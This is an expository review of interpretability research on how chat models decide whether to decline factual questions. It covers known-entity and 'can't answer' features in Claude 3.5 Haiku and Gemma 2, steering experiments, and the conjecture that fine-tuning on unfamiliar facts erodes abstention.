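# Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and the known-entity signal that stops a language model from declining to answer

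## What it means for a language model to know a fact or to decline

Large language models are programs that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn them into chat assistants by training them further. When a chat assistant lacks the information to answer a factual question, it can decline, which researchers call abstention, or it can make up a plausible answer. Later training can cause a model that used to decline to make up answers instead.

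In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended. The model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked who Farrell was. The researchers then trained it on PISTOL, a set of 20 invented contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions and answers about each contract. When they repeated the question, the model answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." A second copy, trained on the same contracts with a method that takes less compute and adds a small number of new weights, gave Ringo Starr as the answer.

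Interpretability research, the study of how models compute their outputs, offers one hypothesis about why a model answers questions it should decline. Some chat models appear to decline factual questions by default, and an internal signal that the person, place or work in the question is known turns this default off. Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know may make familiarity with a name alone enough to turn the default off, even when the model does not know the answer.

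Some direct evidence supports the default and its override. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found internal activity representing "can't answer the question" that is on by default and that familiar entities suppress. The claim about fine-tuning is a conjecture, since no published study appears to have measured the known-entity signal before and after training of this kind. The Farrell case does not test it either, because the original model asked who Farrell was and so gave no sign of recognising the name.

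### Where declining comes from

During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical weights, so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The model seems to learn most of its facts at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example questions with the answers it should give. Developers of chat models usually add preference training, which uses people's judgments about which answers are better.

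Models learn to decline for lack of knowledge largely in these later stages. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) cite Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, which reports that training examples that encourage declining improved the models' scores on factual accuracy. They call this behaviour "knowledge refusal" to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, which a model can turn down even when it has every relevant fact in its weights.

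Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Human annotators or other models write the target answers, which may include facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes a common conjecture that training on such answers teaches the model to state facts that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

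### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

The hypothesis is about a signal inside the model, so reading the model's answers is not enough to test it. As a model processes a text, it keeps a vector of thousands of numbers for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and the layers between them process each token's vector separately. At the last token of a name such as "LeBron James", the vector contains information from the earlier tokens, and Ferrando and colleagues looked there for signs that the model recognised the name.

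Many interpretability researchers assume that properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A direction is a vector, d, usually scaled to length 1. The dot product x·d, the distance x extends along d, then measures how strongly the property is present in a residual-stream vector x. If "this entity is unknown" has a direction, x·d should be high at the end of an invented athlete's name and low at the end of LeBron James's. "Feature" is a looser word for any pattern of internal activity that one can read as standing for a single concept. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

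Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes useful directions hard to find by inspection. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and uses it to rewrite each vector as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant vector, and almost all of the coefficients a₁, a₂, … are zero for any given x. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of nonzero coefficients, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few dictionary entries. These entries, called latents, are learned without labels. Researchers name a latent after looking at the texts on which it is active, so a name like "unknown entity" is an interpretation that further tests may or may not support.

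To build a probe, a researcher instead chooses a property, collects labelled examples of it, and trains a simple classifier to detect it from the model's activations. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used a probe for "is a city" to check how closely a model's representations of made-up place names resembled those of real cities. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

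Steering is a way to find out. While the model runs, the researcher replaces x with a shifted vector:

x ← x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. If d has length 1, the push changes the reading along d from x·d to x·d + α and leaves the part of x perpendicular to d unchanged. If a push along the "unknown entity" direction makes a model decline a question about LeBron James that it would otherwise answer, the direction has some causal influence on declining. But a big enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with random latents for comparison.

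### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's weights, so they infer what the model knows from its answers. A single answer is weak evidence because small changes to the prompt can change it. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked each question many times, in a procedure they named SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, location, France). They wrote ten prompts for each question. Each prompt began with four randomly chosen solved questions of the same type and ended with the question itself. These few-shot prompts show a base model the format. For example, before asking for the occupation of Ron Konopka, a geneticist, they listed four other people with their occupations.

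For each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer, picking its most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, picking tokens partly at random so that less probable ones sometimes came up. With 10 prompts per question, this gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers. The share of correct answers in each group determines the category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question and correct answer |
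|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

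The fact about Scott McGrew is WeaklyKnown. The model's ten greedy answers included "film director" and "actor" but not the correct answer, "journalist", which rules out HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown. The 160 sampled answers included "musician" but also "journalist", and one correct sample is enough to make a fact WeaklyKnown. If all 160 had been wrong, the fact would have been Unknown. For the model in the study, a base version of Google's PaLM 2, 24% of the questions in the dataset were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

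The bar for WeaklyKnown is low enough that a lucky guess can meet it. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact, but few occupations are common, so a model that has learned nothing about McGrew could guess "journalist." The procedure can also mark correct answers as wrong, because it accepts only exact matches. When the researchers checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong, and the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The Unknown label still proved reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, none of the models they report on this point got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. Kaplan and colleagues, who used 20 prompts per question, kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, which excluded the less certain categories in between.

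SLiCK classifies facts, whereas studies of the known-entity signal usually classify entities. Ferrando and colleagues had Gemma 2 models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. A film can therefore count as known even if the model can't name its director. In the hypothesis, familiarity means recognizing the name, whether or not the model can recall the fact in question.

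### Forgetting a fact and losing the habit of declining

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different effects of fine-tuning. One is factual forgetting, a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate it with Bergadena, a made-up name that resembles real city names. After a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it may start to place Milan in Greece too. Gekhman and colleagues also count failures on facts that the model knew before fine-tuning, although their "known" facts include WeaklyKnown ones, which the model never produced as its greedy answer. They leave open whether the weights no longer store the fact or the model fails to retrieve it, so "forgetting" here refers only to the change in the model's answers.

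The other effect is loss of abstention, in which the model invents an answer to a question it previously declined. Shen and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct for the delivery address in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd. The company names were randomly generated, and the model had never learned the address. The original model replied that the contract was not publicly available and asked for details. After full fine-tuning on other contracts, it answered "953 Aupudl Street".

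The choice of model therefore limits what a study can show. A base model without chat training usually has no trained abstention to lose. It may well contain a signal for known entities, as Ferrando and colleagues found in the base version of Gemma 2, but it has no habit of declining that the signal could suppress. The model that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary answers answered 100% of the test questions. It began to decline only when they replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know", and it then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the point where they would normally have stopped training. Results from base models like this one are evidence about factual forgetting but cannot show that fine-tuning destroys abstention, even though Shen and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues when they introduce that failure.

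### New entities and new facts about familiar ones

An unfamiliar fact is one that the model could not produce before fine-tuning, and there are two ways for that to happen. The entity itself may be new. Llama3-8B-Instruct could not give the address of Wnzatj SAS, since Shen and colleagues' dataset had made the company up, and the model remarked that the name looked fictional. Alternatively, the model may recognise the entity and lack only the attribute. When the researchers asked whom Steve Witkoff had met in Moscow on April 11, 2025, the model correctly described Witkoff as a real estate developer but said that it knew of no such meeting. (He met Vladimir Putin.)

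SLiCK classes both kinds of fact as Unknown because its categories depend only on whether the model answers correctly. The difference between them may matter a good deal for the hypothesis. Training a model to answer the Witkoff question would reward it for answering when it recognises the name but lacks the fact, which is the habit the hypothesis describes. For Wnzatj SAS, the known-entity signal should be low to begin with, and training would reward an answer anyway. The model might then learn to ignore the signal, or to answer every question of that form. This is inference from how the signal seems to work, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of training while measuring the signal. The contracts in PISTOL are all between invented companies, so the model that made up an answer about Kevin Farrell had been trained on the kind of fact that fits the hypothesis less directly.

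## The default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the features that switch it off

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". The name of a sport is a likely continuation, so training a model to continue text encourages it to guess one. When the researchers put the question in a chat and asked for a one-word answer, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They wanted to know which internal activity causes this difference.

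### What an attribution graph shows and leaves out

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrives at one output token for one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, and its edges show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It learns to imitate the output of the layers that process each token's vector separately, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activations at one point. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers substituted it for those layers to make what they call a replacement model, and the graph describes that model, not Haiku itself.

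Where the replacement model's activations differ from Haiku's, the researchers add an error node, which makes up the difference but has no interpretation. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns and hold them fixed, so a graph cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another. In another case study in the same paper, on finding the opposite of a word in French, one crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where the model attends, and it did not appear in the graph. The researchers then prune the weaker nodes and group similar features by hand under labels such as "can't answer". They choose these groups and labels before measuring any effect, then test the resulting hypothesis by changing the features in Haiku and observing what it writes.

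### From the name to the answer

The graph for the Batkin question shows how the model produces the first token of its reply, the "I" of "I apologize". There are two competing pathways. In one, sports-related features excite features that promote the name of a sport. The other, stronger pathway leads to the apology.

The default of declining starts with "Assistant" features, which are active on almost any text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. These directly excite the "can't answer" features, so named because they are active on texts in which the assistant questions the premise of a question or says it lacks the information to reply. Since the chat format is enough to excite the "can't answer" features, the researchers infer that they are on by default for every question in a chat.

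The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names excite a group of "unknown name" features, which further excite "can't answer". The unknown-name features also seem to activate whenever a name appears, unless something inhibits them. Their label is less certain than the "can't answer" label, because in ordinary text they are active on last names in general. The researchers chose it based on the features' place in the circuit.

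Michael Jordan's name triggers the same default, but it also activates features specific to Jordan. The Jordan features promote the answer "Basketball" and activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit both "unknown name" and "can't answer". The Jordan features also inhibit "can't answer" directly. As a result, the unknown-name and can't-answer groups were at most a tenth as active as on the Batkin question, and the model answered correctly.

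One pathway therefore supplies the answer, and another suppresses the default of declining. Nothing in the graph guarantees that the default is suppressed only when the model has the answer. The known-answer features are active when someone asks the assistant about people or things it is likely to know about, which doesn't mean it knows the particular fact requested. If they became active for a person about whom the model lacked that fact, the default would be suppressed and the model would have to guess.

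### Raising and suppressing the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by setting one group of features at a time to a new value. Each value is a multiple of the group's highest activity in the unmodified runs, so +5× is five times that level and a negative multiple is below zero. The table gives the most likely start of the reply in each case.

| Question about | Change | Most likely start of the reply |
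|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", opening an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | "I", opening an apology (54%), ahead of "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | An opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
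| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

The third row comes closest to the hypothesis about fine-tuning. The model had no information about Batkin, and raising the known-answer features added none. It only made the model more likely to answer, with a sport picked more or less at random. The apology still had a probability of 9%.

The researchers did not expect the result in the last row. When they raised the unknown-name features to 20 times their highest normal level, the can't-answer features stayed almost as inactive as before, and the model still answered "Basketball". Raising the unknown-name features further broke the model before it made the model decline. A signal that the name is unfamiliar is apparently not enough to restore the default of declining when the model recognises the person, perhaps because the Jordan features also inhibit "can't answer" through a separate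 pathway.

The size of these interventions also calls for caution, because the features never reach five or twenty times their normal peak on ordinary questions. Because they needed such large increases, the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, so some effects of one feature on another are guaranteed to match the graph. The method does not guarantee the change in the model's answer, and the researchers regard that change as the most important check.

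### The researcher whose name the model recognised

Haiku also makes things up when nobody has changed its features. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep-learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

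None of the known-answer features from the Jordan graph were active on the Batson question. When the researchers raised them to 5×, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still declined to cite a title. At 15×, it called him an American author and credited him with an invented work called "The Batson Principle".

On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer features were active without intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups. When the researchers suppressed these known-answer features, both groups became more active, and at the strongest setting, −10×, the model declined to name a paper. The researchers think Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly guessed that it could name one of his papers. They think that once it was committed to an answer, it produced a plausible title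 from what it had learned about his field.

In one of the paper's transcripts, the model goes on to say that the ImageNet paper's main authors were other people, then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. The model had therefore stored at least one correct answer but failed to give it first, so the case is not a pure example of familiarity without knowledge. The experiment supports the claim that the known-answer features let the model answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model had nothing correct to say.

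The features may reflect some access Haiku has to the extent of its own knowledge, or a plausible guess about what it is likely to know, based on who or what the question mentions. Lindsey and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out the second explanation. Such a guess would usually be right, because a model tends to have learned more about famous people than about obscure ones, but it would fail on obscure questions about famous people.

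Haiku made the Karpathy mistake as an ordinary production model. If familiarity already switches off its default of declining, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts cannot be the source of that weakness. It could only make the weakness worse, by letting weaker recognition switch off the default or by making the default easier to switch off.

### How far the evidence reaches

The researchers call their case studies "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but not how common it is. They base their account of this circuit on a handful of questions put to one model. They chose cases in which the method worked, and estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They attribute "at least some" invented answers to a misfire of the known-answer features, but do not estimate what share of Haiku's errors this causes.

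They also did not fine-tune Haiku on unfamiliar facts or trace how the circuit arose. They attribute Haiku's habit of declining to fine-tuning, and the two replies about Batkin fit this view. Ferrando and colleagues found that entity directions from the base Gemma 2 model also steer whether the chat model declines, which suggests that fine-tuning builds on recognition the base model already has. If one round of fine-tuning connected recognition to declining, a later round could plausibly alter the connection, but neither group tested this.

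### The search for the same default in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so an independent test has to use other models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a public software library for finding circuits of features. No published study appears to have used it to reproduce the whole Haiku circuit in an open chat model, from the default of declining to its suppression by a familiar name.

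The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes an informal attempt that reuses the Jordan and Batkin prompts. Its author found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top answer. But these features presumably include what the model has stored about Jordan and basketball, so the increase may not involve a general signal for known entities. Removing all 4,697 from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing as many random features lowered it about as much. The author also looked for features common to well-known people and found 106 that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Removing those had less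 effect than removing random ones. The experiments all used the base version of Gemma 2, which does not decline by default, so they cannot confirm or refute the main claim about Haiku.

Chat models are a better test, and one of them seems to answer by default rather than decline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model from Alibaba. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 were about the period after the model's training data ended, and nearly every question of that type mentioned a year. On 153 questions about obscure facts from before that date, the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never declined. Apparently a recent date, rather than an obscure subject, prompts it to decline.

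Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for latents that distinguish the two kinds of failure. One latent was active every time the model declined, but it was also active on about half of the wrong answers. No latent marked the wrong answers as a group. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and that declining is the special state. The dictionary came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in its activations, so it could have missed a relevant signal, but the model's behaviour also supports the conclusion.

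Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, by contrast declined 475 of the 487 questions about the later period that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Claude as a model that declines by default, and suggests that training after pretraining determines which default a model has. Meta trained its Llama 3 models partly on examples of declining questions that a model had been answering confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no mention of similar training in the report on Qwen3. The explanation is plausible, but Kazei inferred Llama's default from its high rate of declining and did not show that Llama has "can't answer" activity that a familiar name suppresses.

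Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open chat models from five families, including two from the Llama 3 series. They compared the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

Δ = z(answer) − z(decline)

Here z(answer) is the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer, and z(decline) is the highest score among tokens that would begin a statement of ignorance. A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The researchers then split Δ into the contributions of individual parts of the network. Whether a model wrongly answered or correctly declined, the contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of its layers. When it declined, the contributions against answering came after that point. On 27% of unanswerable questions, these later contributions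 were too weak and Δ stayed positive.

This looks like the reverse of a default to decline that recognition switches off. But the two studies tested different things. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and reading passages that lacked the necessary information, so recognising a name was not the issue. Haiku also had one pathway that promoted the name of a sport and another that promoted the apology. The order in which these effects appear does not show which would be stronger if the model had no information about the subject.

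Still, the results from open models are a reason not to assume that other models share Haiku's default. The hypothesis about fine-tuning requires a model that declines by default and answers when it recognizes the entity. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which lost its tendency to decline in Shen and colleagues' experiments, comes from the family that looks more like Claude, but its behaviour alone does not show which circuit is responsible. A model like Qwen3-1.7B already answers obscure questions by default, so an override that fires too easily would have little effect. If fine-tuning made such a model decline less often, it would make more sense to look for the cause in its response to recent dates.

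## Directions for known and unknown entities in open models

Researchers began looking for a known-entity signal in open models before the work on Haiku. Ferrando and colleagues studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The weights are public, so other groups have been able to check the results. Their work confirms that these models distinguish known from unknown entities and that steering can change whether a model declines to answer, but it casts doubt on how much the original latents affect declining at their normal activation levels.

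### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the base models complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", then classified entities as known if the answers gave at least two attributes correctly and unknown if they gave none correctly.

The researchers then recorded which latents were active at the last token of the entity's name. The attribute comes after the name in these statements, so the model has no information at that token about which fact it will need. A latent that distinguishes the two groups at that token must therefore be responding to the entity in general.

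Each latent received a separation score, s:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

As a made-up example, suppose a latent is active on 720 of 800 known players and 80 of 800 unknown ones. Its score for players is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A latent active equally often on both groups would score 0. To find latents that signal an unknown entity, the researchers reversed the subtraction.

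A latent could score well on players because it responds to something specific to basketball. The researchers therefore scored each latent on the four types of entity separately and ranked it by its lowest score. These scores are also invented:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

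Latent B has the higher average but hardly distinguishes known cities from unknown ones, so latent A ranks higher. The researchers also discarded any latent that was active on more than 2% of the tokens in a sample of ordinary text.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top known-entity latent activates on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-entity latent activates on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

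### How well the latents track recognition

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, but probably not half, so it seems the unknown-entity latent does not activate on many unfamiliar names.

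In all three models, the researchers found a correlation below 0.07 between each latent's activity on web text and the probability the model had given to the current token. This counts against the possibility that the latents respond only to how predictable a name is, since famous names are easier to predict from the words before them.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two Gemma 2 2B latents on 800 entities not used to select them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a latent ranks a random pair of entities, one known and one unknown, in the right order. The known-entity latent scored 0.87 and the unknown-entity latent 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5.

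Other models also encode whether an entity is known. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a sparse autoencoder latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba, that detects known entities with an AUROC of 0.81. A simple probe reached 0.89, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sparse autoencoder therefore showed no advantage over the probe.

### Steering the chat model

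For the steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues turned the statements into questions and tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a reply as declining to answer if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". The unmodified model declined to answer some of the questions.

Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message made the model decline almost every question, including where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline only slightly less often, but did lead it to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about. The comparison with random latents used ten latents at the same layer and strength.

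In a separate experiment, they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that lies along the direction d:

W ← W − W d dᵀ

The changed model declined to answer much less often. This is evidence that the chat model normally depends on something along that direction when it declines, whereas adding a direction shows only that the model responds to the addition.

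The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce how often the model declined to answer. The hypothesis about fine-tuning depends on a known-entity signal suppressing declining, but the original experiments give much stronger evidence that an unknown-entity signal causes it.

The pushes were also large, about twice the length of the vector they were added to. Ferrando and colleagues show how the reply to one question changed with the strength, α. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. At α = 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at α = 400 that it could find nothing about him. At α = 500, within the researchers' range of 400 to 550, it called him a professional soccer player. At α = 1,200 the reply began with a fragment of a word.

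Che and Li repeated the steering at α = 400 on 400 questions. They used a language model to judge whether each reply declined to answer, after checking its judgments against human labels. The share of replies that declined rose from 33% to 79%. Counting stock phrases in the same steered replies gave 92%, so the original scoring method probably exaggerated the effect, though the effect was still large.

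### Changes within the normal range

Che and Li then asked whether the unknown-entity latent affects whether the model declines to answer at activation levels the latent reaches on ordinary questions. On 400 further questions about unknown entities, its unmodified activation at the end of the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118.

They set the latent to 15.5, which is higher than about 95% of ordinary readings. The model then declined 38.5% of the questions, up from 37.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Setting the latent to 118 raised the rate to 49%, which is less than in the steering experiment, probably because they now changed only one token.

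They also exchanged readings between matched questions. Gemma 2 2B declined 58% of 148 questions about unknown entities and 30% of the matched questions about known ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. Replacing each known entity's reading on the unknown-entity latent with that of its matched unknown entity closed 12% of this gap.

The exchange that most closely matches the hypothesis gave each unknown entity its partner's higher known-entity reading. This lowered the rate of declining by 5.4 points, or 20% of the gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to 39% of the gap, so the known-entity latent could have a moderate influence or none.

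A single latent may capture only part of what a model represents about familiarity. Che and Li therefore computed another direction by subtracting the average activation for unknown entities from the average for known ones, using entities they did not test on. They swapped the activations' values along this direction in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of questions each model declined.

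| Entity in the question | Reading along the direction | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Its own | 30% | 30% |
| Known | From an unknown entity | 38% | 70% |
| Unknown | Its own | 58% | 75% |
| Unknown | From a known entity | 41% | 72% |

The last row is the best available test in open models of whether ordinary levels of familiarity stop a model from declining. Familiarity closed 61% of the gap in Gemma but only 7% in Llama, even though a reading from an unknown entity was almost enough to make Llama decline questions about known ones.

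The Llama result is some evidence against the hypothesis, because Shen and colleagues used a closely related model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. If its mechanism is similar, a rise in this one reading would not explain the loss. But Che and Li changed the reading at only one token in one layer, and they point out that later layers can compensate for a local change. Llama may also carry the same information elsewhere.

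Another of their experiments suggests that other pathways matter. At an earlier layer, they made the readings for unknown entities more like those for known ones, which made the models decline less often. They then restored the original reading at layer 15, but this reversed only 9% of the reduction in Gemma and 26% in Llama.

The small effects of exchanging single latents do not refute the earlier experiment on the weights, because that experiment affected every layer and token. This difference in scope mattered when Che and Li tested a direction for following an instruction to refuse. Removing the direction everywhere lowered refusals by 45 points, compared with 5 points when they removed it at one token in one layer.

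### The same kind of direction in a newer model

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a stronger effect in Gemma-4-12B, a more recent Google chat model. The questions were in Polish and covered 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The direction was again the difference between average activations for known and unfamiliar entities.

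Without steering, the model declined 24% of the questions about well-known athletes. Steering it away from familiarity raised this to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Steering with random directions of the same size never made it decline and often turned its replies into nonsense.

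This direction could eliminate declining, unlike the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. The steering vector was only about an eighth as long as the residual-stream vector, but Brzezinka applied it at every token while the model wrote its reply. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it. Brzezinka therefore claims that the direction can control declining, but leaves open whether the model's own familiarity signal normally does so.

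In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also report changing a model's behaviour by steering along directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities.

A model can have a known-entity signal and still not decline to answer, as Brzezinka found in three other models. A probe distinguished real Polish entities from invented ones in Qwen3-14B and in two models adapted to Polish, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. None of the three declined once in 1,600 answers. This fits Kazei's finding that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B answers by default.

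Even in Gemma-4-12B, familiarity alone does not determine whether the model declines to answer. The model declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a special caution about biographies.

### Attention to the name

The entity directions may also affect how a model retrieves facts. Each attention layer has several heads, which assign weights to earlier tokens and copy information from them in proportion to those weights. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the heads that carry an entity's attributes to the position where the model produces its answer. They replaced activations in a run on an unknown entity with those from a run on a known one, and measured how far this restored the known entity's answer.

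Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, were important for all four types of entity. When the entity was the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, both promoted the word "Clippers", the name of one of his teams. These heads attended more to the end of a name when the entity was known. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name reduced this attention, even for a known entity, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

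The researchers compared the average change in attention across later heads with the changes from ten random latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked latent worked better.

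A wrongly high known-entity signal might therefore make the model less likely to decline and also strengthen its attempts to retrieve facts it does not have. This is an inference, because the experiments on attention had the model complete statements and did not measure whether it declined.

The known-entity latent may also have little effect on retrieval at ordinary activation levels. Che and Li asked questions about the same entity under a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the common name raised the latent's activation and increased accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the latent's activation into the rare-name question lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at the same place raised it by 10.6 points, so the information that improved the answers was in that vector but mostly outside this latent.

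### From the base model to the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents using the base model, and the sparse autoencoders were also trained on activations from base models processing ordinary text. Because the directions still steer the chat model, the researchers suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism for recognising entities instead of building a new one.

The first part of this claim is well supported, because the latents distinguish known from unknown entities before any chat training. The evidence that chat training connected these latents to declining is weaker. It comes from large pushes, which may act through pathways the model does not normally use, and from the change to the weights. Che and Li's results for Gemma are stronger but do not establish this connection, because they computed their direction from the chat model and did not show that the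 base model already had it.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues provide evidence in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) that recognising an entity and declining to answer are separate in Gemma 2 2B. They compared directions that distinguish real from invented entities with a direction that promotes openings such as "No" and "cannot". One detection direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the declining direction and another had −0.06, so both were nearly perpendicular to it. When they added the second detection direction to the model's activations, the model declined less and invented more.

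This resembles the separate "unknown name" and "can't answer" features in Haiku. Chat training would then have to connect the two.

Galeone and colleagues also found a cosine of 0.12 between the two directions in the base model, and they conclude that pretraining determines how the directions are related. But for this comparison they computed both directions from the weights that turn the final activations into scores for words. The unchanged angle shows that chat training hardly altered those weights in this respect. Chat training could still have changed how earlier layers connect recognizing an entity to declining to answer.

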